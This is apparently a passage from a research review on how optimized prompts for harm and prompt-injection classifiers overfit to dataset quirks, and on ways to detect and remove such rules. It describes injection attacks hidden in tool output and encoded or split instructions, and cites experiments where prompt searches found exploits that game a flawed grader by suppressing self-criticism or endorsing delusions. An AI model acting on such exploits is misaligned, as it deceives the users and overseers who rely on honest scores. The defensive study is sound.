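Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Large Language Models Against Distribution Shifts*, tested whether optimized prompts work on datasets other than the one used in the search. They used an early optimizer called APE and a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 on 16 datasets from six language tasks, none of them about harm. For each pair of datasets in the same task, they tested two prompts on the second dataset, one tuned on the first and one tuned on the second. Testing both prompts on the same dataset controls for differences in difficulty between datasets.

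| Task | Tuned on | Tested on | Score of this prompt | Score of a prompt tuned on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether reviews are positive | Yelp | Flipkart | 78.4 | 85.1 |
| Judging whether reviews are positive | Flipkart | Yelp | 69.1 | 79.7 |
| Reading comprehension | Questions with numerical answers | Questions answered with a phrase | 20.1 | 63.1 |
| Common-sense questions | OpenbookQA | SocialIQA | 79.9 | 75.6 |
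| Language inference | RTE | HANS | 67.2 | 68.4 |

The largest loss was in reading comprehension. The prompts tuned on numerical answers may have told the model to answer with a number, which would help on one set of questions but badly hurt performance on the other. In the common-sense task, the prompt from the other dataset did better. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that OpenbookQA's more varied questions led to a more general prompt.

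Prompts tuned on RTE, an ordinary inference dataset, lost only about one point on HANS, a test set designed to catch models that rely on word overlap, so there is little sign that the search taught the model to rely on overlap. Losses on the review datasets tended to be smaller when the tuning and test datasets had similar wording and proportions of each label, but neither kind of similarity explained the results on every task.

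*TextReg* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem, where a search raises a prompt's score on its training data but widens the gap between that score and its score on different data. The paper attributes this partly to optimizers adding narrow rules to the prompt. In one of its examples, a counting task, "List every item before counting" is useful for any question, but a rule that tomatoes count as vegetables only helps with questions that mention tomatoes.

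Their optimizer discourages long prompts and narrow rules. On reasoning tests that differed from the training data, its prompts were up to 11.8 points more accurate than those from TextGrad, another optimizer that uses written criticism. This supports the idea that narrow rules reduce accuracy on new data, although 11.8 points was their best result and the tasks had nothing to do with harm. A labeling quirk may also be harder to remove with this optimizer, because a rule like "flag role play" is short and applies to a large share of the texts.

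### Repeating the prompt search for each left-out dataset

Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, come closest to using LODO on optimized harm prompts. They gave GPT-5.4 a text and a separate harm classifier's verdict on it, and asked whether the verdict was correct. Companies could use this check when privacy rules prevent people from reading users' messages. The texts came from 13 safety and security datasets, and the classifiers were Granite Guardian, Qwen3Guard and GPT-OSS-Safeguard.

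This task is related to detecting harm, since a model that can identify harmful texts can use that ability to check the verdict. But a prompt can also improve by describing the classifier's typical errors. Granite Guardian missed 59% of harmful texts and wrongly flagged 10% of harmless ones, so a rule to distrust its "benign" verdicts would often help. Such a rule doesn't depend on quirks in the texts' labels.

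Faulkner and colleagues compared three prompts, each with ten labeled examples. The fixed prompt had handwritten instructions and a balanced selection of examples. The hybrid kept those instructions, but software chose the examples. For the fully optimized prompt, MIPROv2 rewrote the main instruction and chose the examples, starting again for each left-out dataset. The table shows the average percentage of verdicts that GPT-5.4 judged correctly across the 13 left-out datasets.

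| Classifier | Classifier's own accuracy | Fixed prompt | Hybrid | Fully optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 58 | 84.0 | 82.5 | 81.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 68 | 76.1 | 78.9 | 77.7 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 69 | 81.5 | 82.7 | 81.1 |

On unseen datasets, the fully optimized prompts did no better on average than the fixed prompt (80.2% versus 80.5%). The hybrid averaged 81.4% and beat the fully optimized prompts for all three classifiers. Faulkner and colleagues write that the hybrid was the best of the three prompts for every classifier, but in their own results the fixed prompt scored higher for Granite Guardian.

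They suggest that keeping a general instruction reduces overfitting to the kinds of attacks in the source datasets. That is plausible, but the hybrid's advantage over full optimization is only 0.6 to 1.6 points. Different software also chose the examples for the two prompts, so the instruction may not explain the advantage. All the scores are from unseen datasets, so they don't show how much each prompt's performance dropped from its source datasets. The clearest result is that rewriting the instruction brought no reliable benefit on new sources.

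### Public prompts and new ones

A developer can also test a classifier on prompts written after its release or kept private. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten trained classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new red-team prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. With 145 prompts, the margin of error is about eight points, so chance can't explain the 57-point drop.

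The mix of harmful and harmless prompts also changed. About 500 of the public prompts are harmless, but only ten of the new ones are. This change lowers the accuracy of any classifier that misses most harmful prompts. The last two columns below remove this effect by counting only harmful prompts. They are calculated from Young's published totals, and the ranges cover every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts. All figures are percentages.

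| Classifier | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harm caught, public | Harm caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 90–91 | 29–36 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1 | 41.5 | 84–85 | 37–44 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8 | 46.9 | 82–83 | 43–50 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5 | 29.7 | 32–34 | 24–32 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 21–22 | 19–27 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 49–51 | 46–53 |

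Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy falls by 26 points, but it catches about the same share of harmful prompts in both sets, so the drop comes almost entirely from the change in the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. Qwen3Guard's accuracy falls at least partly because the share of harmful prompts it catches drops from nine tenths to about a third.

Young considers Granite Guardian 3.2 5B the best at generalizing because its accuracy falls least. But it catches only about half of the harmful prompts in either set and wrongly blocks about a third of the harmless ones. A classifier that is already inaccurate has little room to get worse, so the size of the drop is a poor way to choose between classifiers.

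Young suggests that the classifiers may have seen the public prompts during training (contamination), but acknowledges that the results can't prove it. The new prompts are also harder. Most of the public harmful prompts are known jailbreaks or direct requests, while the largest groups of new ones present a request as research or ordinary business.

Some of the new prompts may also reflect a different definition of harm. In one, the user claims to work for a vendor and asks how to get access to a company database. In another, the user asks what protects against social engineering (tricks that get people to reveal secrets). An honest vendor or a new security employee could send either message, and passing it would be reasonable under many policies. The annotators agreed closely on the labels for the new prompts, but this shows only that they applied the same definition. Young also points out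 that the prompts may favor attack styles that their writer expected to succeed.

Young tried seven prompt templates with five of the classifiers. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only one point, while ShieldGemma-2B's varied by almost 21. Young takes Qwen3Guard's consistency as a sign that it had learned general ideas about safety. Yet Qwen3Guard had the largest drop on the new prompts, so a classifier can be insensitive to the wording of its instructions and still depend heavily on the kind of text it judges.

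### Checking for contamination directly

Liu (2026, *Passing the Test You Trained On*) could test for contamination because the makers of one detector, PIGuard, had published its training data. Liu compared 15 detectors on BIPIA and on simulations of AI agents in which an attacker hides an instruction in something the agent reads, such as a calendar entry or product name. To make the detectors comparable, Liu set each one's cutoff to flag 1% of the harmless texts in each benchmark.

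PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA, more than any other detector, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, an agent benchmark. Its training data included 1,116 texts from BIPIA, but exact copies of attacks can't account for the high score, because the 95.1% covers only attacks whose wording doesn't appear in the training data. Including attacks that do appear raises the rate only to 97.9%.

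In a more controlled comparison, Liu inserted 62 attacks from InjecAgent into product names in τ-bench, another agent simulation. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62, but as short prompts instead of inside tool output. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the texts containing those 53 attacks and 55.8% of the texts containing the other nine. With only nine unseen attacks, the small difference means little, but there is no sign that training on the wording helped.

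Liu concludes that a detector works on texts whose form resembles its training data. Horizon-Labs' detector, the best on both agent benchmarks, was trained on data that had no detectable overlap with either but contained instructions hidden in tool output. It caught 82% of the attacks in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench, but only 38% in BIPIA. This suggests that when tuning a prompt, removing copied examples isn't enough to make a test independent. If the tuning and test data are both short chat messages, the test may show little about how well the prompt works on emails or tool output.

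Liu also tested prompted judges, and one of them shows how a different definition of harm can cause a drop in detection. With a handwritten prompt, Qwen2.5 7B caught 57% of the attacks in AgentDojo and 54% in τ-bench, but only 15% in BIPIA. The judge had to decide whether a text tries to make the assistant do something the user hadn't requested. The examples in AgentDojo are all of this kind, such as sending money, but BIPIA also includes attacks that only change the form of an answer, such as having the assistant reply in code. The judge caught 1% of these, compared with 61% to 69% of attacks involving harmful program code. Liu didn't try other prompts, so the wording may not be the only reason, but it makes sense that a prompt defining harm as unwanted actions would miss attacks that only change an answer's format.

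### A detector outside its task

In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) report an even larger drop. The injection detector ProtectAI v2 had an F1 of 1.000 on a test of 50 prompts and 0.000 on JBB-Behaviors, a public set of 200 prompts. They had a language model write the 50 prompts, and they acknowledge that some may repeat publicly known attacks. They interpret the drop as evidence that ProtectAI had memorized attacks.

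A simpler explanation is that ProtectAI was designed to detect injections, while the harmful half of JBB-Behaviors consists of direct requests for harmful content, without hidden instructions or tricks. Fomin's results on the larger collection fit this explanation, since ProtectAI caught none of the plain harmful requests but 74% of jailbreaks and every attempt to extract a password. Memorization isn't needed to explain the zero, though it may also have contributed to the perfect score.

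Neves and colleagues' detector, GuardNet, scored an F1 of 0.92 on the 50 prompts and 0.71 on JBB-Behaviors, each at the cutoff that gave the best score on that test. The 0.92 depends heavily on the cutoff and would have been 0.77 at the usual 0.5. Because half of JBB-Behaviors is harmful, a detector that flagged everything would score 0.67, only slightly below GuardNet's 0.71. At its best cutoff there, GuardNet flagged 53% of the harmless prompts. Four general language models, given the same task without special training, scored between 0.43 and 0.83, so changing the model can shift the score by more than the drop between the two tests.

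### Comparing the optimized prompt with its seed

Many of these rival explanations affect any classifier that takes the test. Harder attacks, an unfamiliar text format or a task that the classifier wasn't designed for would usually lower the scores of a seed prompt as well as an optimized one. Running both prompts with the same model on both datasets therefore gives a better measure of what the search did:

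extra loss = (O₁ − S₁) − (O₂ − S₂)

O and S are the accuracies of the optimized and seed prompts, 1 marks a random test split of the tuning data, and 2 marks the unseen dataset. If the seed prompt falls from 88% to 70% and the optimized prompt from 90% to 72%, the extra loss is zero, and the unseen dataset is probably just harder. In the earlier template example, with the harm-judging prompt as the seed, the seed stays at 88% while the template rule falls from 90% to 50%. The extra loss is 40 points, which must come from something the search changed.

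Contamination also mostly cancels out, since both prompts use the same model. A change in the mix of classes may still affect the comparison. If the search made a prompt stricter, its accuracy will fall on a dataset with more harmless messages, even if the prompt has learned no quirk. Developers can check for this by calculating the extra loss separately for the missed-attack rate and the benign pass rate.

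A large extra loss in accuracy doesn't show that the search learned a quirk, because it may have correctly learned a policy that the second dataset doesn't share. If the tuning labels mark every request for medical advice as forbidden, a prompt with this rule will lose accuracy on a dataset that allows such requests. To tell a quirk from a policy difference, a developer has to read the new rules and test them on matched pairs, where only the harm or only the suspected cue changes.

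## Finding and removing rules that track quirks

A team that suspects a labeling quirk can start with the labeled examples before looking at the tuned prompt. The first test is to predict the label from something that shouldn't decide it, such as a text's length, source or first three words, much like the partial-input baselines used in natural language inference. The team finds the best guess at the label for each length or source on half of the examples and scores those guesses on the other half.

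*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* reports that position barely predicts the label in 3,433 of its artificial prompts, where a malicious or harmless instruction appears either inside a quoted document or after it. Guessing that the instructions inside are malicious and the others harmless is right 54.4% of the time, compared with 50% for giving every prompt the same label. In the template dataset from the earlier example, guessing from the role-play template alone would be right 90% of the time.

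A high score shows that the data contain a cue, but the tuned prompt may not use it, and the cue may be partly legitimate, as encoded text is. A low score can also mislead, because two features may predict the label only in combination. For example, if long emails and short chat messages tend to be attacks, while short emails and long chat messages don't, neither length nor format alone will predict much.

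The team can also check for false alarms just by running the classifier. It runs the classifier with the seed prompt and then with the tuned one, each time comparing the share of harmless role-play messages flagged with the share of other harmless messages flagged. If tuning raised false alarms mainly for role play, the search has probably made the classifier more sensitive to role play. This check is less reliable when the quirk is strong, because few harmless messages then contain role play. If only 10% do, a test set with 100 harmless messages has about ten of them, and a difference of two or three flagged messages could easily be luck.

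### Reading the tuned prompt

Next, a reviewer lists every rule that the search added to the seed prompt. For each rule, the reviewer tries to think of a harmless text that it would flag and a harmful text that it would pass. Such examples are fairly hard to find for "Flag requests for help with hurting someone." They are easy to find for "Flag role play," which would flag a novelist's scene about smugglers and pass a plain question about poisoning a reservoir. A rule with such obvious counterexamples needs further tests, unless the policy calls for it.

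In their planted-cue experiment, Biddulph and Carroll measured how much a reader can learn this way. In one task, a model must link two words through common phrases and then list everything that might be wrong with its answer. A language model grades the whole response, so admitting a flaw can lower the score. GPT-5 judged that 31 of the 99 prompts for this task included an instruction to hold back criticism. With 87% of those 31, the model held back criticism at least 40% of the time. Among 39 prompts that rarely had this effect, GPT-5 flagged only two.

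Exploits were harder to spot by reading the prompts when nobody had asked the search for them. Only one ordinary search on the word task found prompts that made the model hold back criticism more than 60% of the time, and GPT-5 recognized the strategy in 32% of its checks on those prompts. It recognized it in 93% of its checks on equally effective prompts from searches that had been asked for exploits.

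Some prompts produce the effect indirectly. In an earlier version of the word task, one prompt combined a ban on weak links with an instruction to make every chain three words long. The model typically gave a three-word chain with a weak link and didn't mention the weakness. A harm classifier's prompt could likewise make the model flag more role play without containing a rule about it, for example by telling the model to act as a suspicious security analyst.

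A reader also won't find a rule for something the model already does. In that earlier version, the model rarely criticized its own answers under any prompt, so the search didn't need to add an instruction against criticism. Similarly, if a model flags most role play before tuning, the tuned prompt may never mention role play, and the tendency would be visible only in the model's verdicts under the seed prompt.

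### Deleting one rule at a time

To find out what a rule does, the team can delete only that rule and score the edited prompt on both the source data and a held-out dataset. The table gives the likely explanations.

| Source score after deletion | Held-out score after deletion | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Rises | The rule follows a quirk, or a policy that the held-out dataset doesn't share |
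| Falls | Falls | The rule helps detect harm, or both datasets have the same quirk |
| Barely changes | Barely changes | The model ignores the rule, or another rule has the same effect |
| Rises | Rises | The rule hurts on both datasets and probably survived by luck |

In the template example, going back from the template rule to the judgment of harm would lose two points on the source data and gain 38 on the new data. Real results will rarely be so clear, partly because a prompt can contain several rules that track the same quirk, such as "flag role play" and "flag messages that give the assistant a character". Deleting either one changes little while the other remains, so the team should also delete all the rules about one cue together.

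Small samples cause false discoveries. Suppose a deletion changes 30 verdicts on the held-out dataset, improving 20 and worsening 10. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, a result at least this favorable would occur about 5% of the time. A team that tested 12 such rules, none of which mattered, would have about a 46% chance of seeing at least one result that good. The team should repeat the test on new texts before acting on a surprising deletion.

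### Matched pairs

To test for role play with matched pairs, a team could take 40 harmful requests and 40 harmless ones on the same topics, then write each request twice, once plainly and once inside a role-play scene. The counts in this table are invented.

| Kind of text | Texts | Flagged with seed prompt | Flagged with tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, plain | 40 | 35 | 26 |
| Harmful, role play | 40 | 34 | 39 |
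| Harmless, plain | 40 | 4 | 2 |
| Harmless, role play | 40 | 6 | 19 |

With the tuned prompt, adding role play raises the number of harmful requests flagged from 26 to 39 and harmless ones from 2 to 19. With the seed prompt, adding role play changes these counts by only one and two. The search has therefore made the classifier treat role play as a sign of harm. The classifier still responds to harm itself, since without role play it flags 26 harmful requests and only 2 harmless ones.

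The seed prompt gets 139 of the 160 matched texts right (86.9%) and the tuned prompt 124 (77.5%). On a dataset like the template example, with role play in 90% of harmful texts and 10% of harmless ones, the seed prompt would score 87.4% and the tuned prompt 92.5% at the flagging rates in the table. The tuned prompt would therefore score five points higher on a random test split of that dataset, although it scores nine points lower on the matched texts.

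Pairs that differ only in the role-play are hard to write. The role-play version is usually longer than the plain one, so the classifier may be reacting to length. A third version with an equally long but ordinary introduction would help separate the effect of length from that of role-play. Role-play can also change how harmful the request is, for instance by turning a request for working instructions into a request for dialogue about them. And if the policy forbids the assistant to pose as a doctor, adding that role changes the correct label. People should check the labels of both versions without seeing the classifier's verdicts.

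Matched pairs also test only the cues that somebody thought of. A team that wrote pairs for role play would learn nothing about questions that begin with "Share".

### Searching for shortcuts automatically

*UNMASK* describes software that looks for such unsuspected cues and then tests whether a trained classifier uses them. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, such as a test for whether the text has more than three second-person pronouns.
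2. Software runs the patterns on 5,000 examples and keeps those that predict a label in one part of the data and again in another. It discards patterns that are nearly universal within a class or predict poorly, then selects ten.
3. For each pattern, the software looks at texts that have the pattern but not the label it predicts. It continues only if the classifier chooses that label more often there than when the pattern is absent.
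4. GPT-4o makes small edits that remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and another model, Qwen3-32B, checks the meaning. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again.

The main measure is the average change in the classifier's probability for the label y that the pattern predicts:

Δp = average of [P(y | edited text) − P(y | original text)]

The classifier counts as using the pattern if removing it lowers this probability by more than three percentage points and the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The test compares matched pairs that are meant to differ only in that pattern.

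| Training data | Classifier | Patterns tested by editing or screening | Patterns the classifier used |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, language inference | BERT | 10 | 9 |
| MultiNLI, language inference | RoBERTa | 10 | 6 |
| CivilComments, toxicity | BERT | 10 | 10, or 9 in a stricter test |
| CivilComments, toxicity | RoBERTa | 10 | 10 |
| SST-2, sentiment | BERT | 5 | 0 |
| IMDB, sentiment | BERT | 8 | 0 |

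On MultiNLI, the software found word overlap, negation and hypothesis length without being given them in advance. It also found that pairing "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis is strongly linked to contradiction, but neither classifier used that pattern.

The toxicity results are closest to harm classification. Six of the ten patterns in CivilComments contained words for groups of people, and together they covered six of the dataset's eight identity groups. The ten single words that best predicted the label were all insults, so looking only at those would have missed the group words.

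Another toxicity pattern was derogatory language, which is hard to call a quirk. Removing an insult may also make a comment less toxic, in which case the classifier should lower its score. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept their correct label, but this doesn't show whether the comments became milder. In the main toxicity test, GPT-4o also removed several patterns at once from some texts, which can make each pattern look more influential than it is. The stricter test removed one pattern and kept the others.

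In the sentiment data, words of praise strongly predicted a positive label, but removing them while keeping the sentiment hardly changed the classifier's answers. *UNMASK* treats this as a successful check because such words express what the task measures. The result comes from one training run with one type of classifier.

A team could run the same procedure on a prompted classifier by comparing its verdicts before and after each edit, or its probabilities for BLOCK and ALLOW if the model provides them. The team would also need to test the seed prompt to find out what the prompt search added. A code pattern can capture length or a repeated phrase, but not a shortcut based on topic or style.

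### Editing the prompt

A team that finds a bad rule can delete it. Biddulph and Carroll had Gemini 3 Pro remove the exploit from prompts that GEPA had tuned. Across their tasks, the edited prompts lowered the flawed score that the search had maximized, raised the score the researchers cared about, and led the model to use the exploits less often. A team that deletes a quirk can expect a similar tradeoff, with a lower score on the source data.

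The editor in these tests received a description of the exploit. When Biddulph and Carroll instead gave it only the instruction to remove strategies that take advantage of flaws in the scoring, the results were very similar on the multiple-choice and delusion tasks but much worse on the word task.

| Prompt for the word task | True score, from 0 to 1 | Responses that used the exploit |
|---|---|---|
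| After the search, unedited | 0.39 | 47% |
| Editor knew the exploit | 0.49 | 25% |
| Editor had only a general description | 0.41 | 43% |

The uninformed editor left in instructions such as "Do NOT include critique", which looks harmless unless you know that every user in the task asks for criticism. An uninformed editor might also leave in "Treat role play as an attack" for the same reason, so the editor needs the results of the earlier tests as well as the prompt.

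Editing out a rule can leave related wording in the prompt. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (2026), a post about an earlier version of the experiment, Biddulph reports that leftover wording sometimes still led the model to use the exploit, though less often than before. In one prompt for the delusion task, an instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID" made the model support users' delusions with pseudoscience. Biddulph suggests that a person could catch most leftovers, because each search ends with a single prompt they can read in full.

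The instructions that remain after the edit also matter. One prompt for the delusion task had separate instructions for trusting and skeptical users. The editor removed the test for trust and the instructions for trusting users, so the sensible instructions for skeptics then applied to everyone. Editing another prompt, for questions with fake grading code, left only an instruction about the answer's format. If a harm classifier's prompt is just "flag role play and allow everything else", deleting that rule leaves no definition of harm, so the team would have to restore the one from the seed prompt.

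Shortening a prompt makes its rules easier to review but doesn't remove exploits. Biddulph and Carroll had Gemini 3 Pro divide a prompt into pieces and propose sets of pieces to delete. It made five proposals in each of 20 rounds, and software scored the shortened prompts and kept the best ones at each length. In all three tasks, the prompts could be cut by more than half while keeping at least 95% of the score, and they still stated the exploit openly.

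Shortening a prompt can keep a rule that tracks a quirk and remove a useful instruction, because the software measures shortened prompts by the same flawed score. When the prompt about black squares was cut from 664 characters to 208, its score fell from 0.89 to 0.82. The shorter prompt kept the rule to choose the option with a square but lost the instruction to answer from factual knowledge when there was no square. A harm classifier's prompt could likewise lose its definition of harm and keep "flag role play" if the model judges harm about as well without the definition. Scoring each shortened version on held-out data would help prevent this.

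### Limiting length and narrow rules

Another approach is to discourage bad rules during the search. TextReg, the optimizer from Fu and colleagues, does this by penalizing a prompt's inefficiency, which they define as

I(p) = C(p) × W(p), with W(p) = 1 − average scope of the rules in p

C(p) is the prompt's length in tokens. A rule's scope, from 0 to 1, is its average relevance to the inputs the prompt should handle. A 200-token prompt whose rules have an average scope of 0.9 has an inefficiency of 20. If the search adds 100 tokens of special cases and the average scope falls to 0.6, the inefficiency rises to 120.

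In principle, the search should minimize the prompt's errors plus a penalty proportional to I(p). Nobody can measure the scope of a rule exactly, though, so TextReg uses language models to approximate the penalty in three stages:

1. It filters the written criticism of the current prompt. A language model keeps suggestions that apply broadly and discards those about style or single cases. It also consults a running list of rules from earlier rounds, where repeated appearances count as evidence that a rule is general.
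2. It compares the current prompt with the previous one. If the prompt has grown beyond a set limit, or a language model judges that its rules have become narrower, TextReg writes advice to shorten or generalize them.
3. It rewrites the prompt. The correction from the first stage comes first, and the advice from the second only affects how to word it, so a useful rule can stay even if it makes the prompt longer.

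Fu and colleagues tuned prompts on three-object puzzles and grade-school arithmetic, then tested them on five- and seven-object puzzles and two other arithmetic datasets. The table shows the average of their published accuracies over four small models. TextGrad optimizes prompts without the penalty, and the fixed prompt is a standard request to reason step by step.

| Test tasks | Fixed prompt | TextGrad | TextReg |
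|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction, 5 and 7 objects | 52.3% | 48.0% | 54.2% |
| Tracking shuffled objects, 5 and 7 objects | 54.3% | 58.5% | 66.2% |
| Arithmetic, two other datasets | 91.5% | 88.9% | 91.4% |

TextReg beat TextGrad in 23 of 24 combinations of model and dataset, by 5.5 points on average over all 24. On these new tasks, TextGrad's prompts did worse than the fixed prompt in 14 of the 24. Some of this may come from the change of model, because a fifth model had run the prompts during tuning. Removing any one of TextReg's three stages lowered average accuracy on the puzzles for all four test models.

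The penalty can favor a short, broad quirk. "Flag role play and allow everything else" applies to every text, so its narrowness and inefficiency are both 0, the best possible value. A careful definition of harm with exceptions for news reports and medical questions would have a much higher inefficiency. The list of recurring rules has the same weakness, because a quirk found throughout the dataset will repeatedly produce the same suggestion. TextReg should help against a rule that fits one odd message, such as the one about child grooming, but rejecting "flag role play" requires other evidence.

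### Changing the examples

If the quirk comes from the data, the most direct repair is to change the examples before searching again. In the template dataset, a team could keep 100 texts from each combination of harm and template. The template would then no longer predict harm, so a rule that tracks it would score no better than chance. But this discards 1,600 of the 2,000 texts, and with fewer texts, a bad rule is more likely to score well by luck. Where possible, a better option is to write or collect more of the rare combinations, such as harmless role play.

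*UNMASK* tested a similar repair on trained toxicity classifiers. It used its patterns to form balanced groups and retrained only each classifier's last layer on them. Accuracy in the worst of 16 groups (the toxic and the harmless comments about each of eight identities) rose from 59% to 72% for BERT and from 56% to 72% for RoBERTa. BERT's average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. An earlier study that labeled the groups by hand reached 70% in the worst group.

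Balancing can also make a classifier miss harm. When a different repair method used the patterns from *UNMASK* instead of a list of insults, the classifier did better on harmless comments about all eight groups but worse on toxic comments about all eight. The weaker link between identity and toxicity let through more abuse aimed at these groups.

The injection dataset with nearly balanced positions shows that fixing one cue can create another. Its 5,441 prompts also include harmless ones with typical attack words, such as a question about ignoring spaces in code. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* withheld three attack types from training: encoded instructions, instructions split into pieces that the model must join, and attacks in other languages. The trained detector caught every test attack of the familiar types and 88% of the split instructions, but only 18% of the encoded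 ones.

Adding just 24 encoded and split attacks to the training data raised accuracy from 66.7% to 96.5% on a test with the remaining attacks of those types and 418 harmless prompts. This seemed to solve the problem, but the training data still had no harmless prompts that were encoded or split. A further test applied each of several new encodings and ways of splitting a text to both malicious and harmless instructions. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on the 50 texts in each row.

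| Kind of text | Before adding the 24 attacks | After |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, encoded | 23.3 | 96.0 |
| Harmless, encoded | 92.0 | 9.3 |
| Malicious, split | 96.0 | 100.0 |
| Harmless, split | 76.7 | 35.3 |

Overall accuracy on these 200 texts fell from 72% to 60%. The detector had learned to treat encoded text as an attack, so it would nearly always have blocked a programmer who asked for help decoding a harmless file. Only the matched design revealed this, because the ordinary test, like the training data, had no harmless encoded prompts. Adding some to the training data is the obvious next step, which the paper leaves to future work.

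Balancing the positions didn't make the detector generalize, either. It caught only 22% of the 60 human-written injections in Deepset's test set, though it correctly let through all 56 legitimate messages. A team that removes known cues from artificial examples still needs real messages from other sources.

### Asking experts about disputed cases

Some apparent quirks come from a vague policy, and balancing cannot decide what the policy should be. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied how to improve a codebook for labeling what tutors do in math lessons. Six language models from different companies used an early version of the codebook to label 6,595 statements by tutors. The researchers then looked for the statements the models disagreed on most, taking disagreement as a sign that the codebook was unclear.

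Two education experts gave feedback on these cases by editing revisions that a language model had written, answering its questions about unclear rules, or labeling 60 disputed statements each and explaining their choices. A language model turned the answers and explanations into new rules. He and colleagues tested every version on 4,032 other statements that the experts had labeled.

| Codebook | Hours per expert | Accuracy of the models' labels |
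|---|---|---|
| Early version | – | 53.4% |
| Revised by a language model alone | 0 | 53.1% |
| Experts edited the model's revisions | 0.9 | 52.0–53.7% |
| Experts answered questions | 3.0 | 55.2–60.5% |
| Experts labeled disputed cases and gave reasons | 2.8 | 64.9% |
| Experts' own final version | About 300 for the whole project | 57.8% |

Feedback in the form of labels with reasons worked best, producing a codebook that beat the one the experts had developed over six months. Comparing the hours spent on each codebook isn't fair, because the experts had finished those six months of work before they gave this feedback. The same two experts also supplied the test labels, so the better-scoring codebook may partly reflect their personal labeling habits.

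For harm labels, the written reasons may be as useful as the revised rules. If an annotator explains a label with "the user asked the assistant to pretend", a reviewer can see the habit and check whether the policy supports it. However, looking for disagreement between models won't reveal a quirk they all share. If all six models treat role play as suspicious, they will agree on harmless role play, and no expert will review those cases. A team should therefore also give experts some cases on which the models agree, especially texts that contain a suspected cue.

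### A procedure for a team

Researchers have tested parts of the following procedure on trained harm classifiers, but we are mostly inferring from other tasks that it would work on optimized harm prompts.

1. Before the search, measure how well length, source, opening words and position predict the label, and add examples of rare combinations to both classes. The toxicity and injection experiments support balancing for trained classifiers. For prompt search on harm labels, the benefit is inferred.
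2. Set aside two datasets from other sources, one for testing deletions and one for the final check, so that selection luck doesn't inflate the final score. This precaution applies to any classifier.
3. Run the search several times and list the rules that the seed didn't have. A reader of *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* proposed repeated runs to see whether the results converge. A rule that appears once may be luck, while a rule that keeps appearing may describe either harm or a quirk. This step is inferred.
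4. Have someone read the rules with the results of step 1 at hand, and ask annotators to explain the labels behind any suspicious rule. Biddulph and Carroll tested reading on planted exploits and He and colleagues tested written reasons on tutoring data, so both are inferences for harm.
5. Delete suspicious rules one at a time, and then all the rules about the same cue together. Score each version on the source data and the first held-out dataset. Removing exploits worked in the planted-cue experiment, but using the two scores to identify quirks in harm prompts is inferred.
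6. Run the seed and tuned prompts on matched pairs for each cue that is still in doubt. The injection and toxicity experiments used such comparisons on trained harm classifiers, and the comparison between a seed and a tuned prompt is an extension of them.
7. Edit the prompt, then compare it with the seed on new matched pairs and the second held-out dataset, with separate missed-attack and benign pass rates. If the edited prompt isn't better, keep the seed. Faulkner and colleagues' results on unseen safety datasets make this a realistic outcome.
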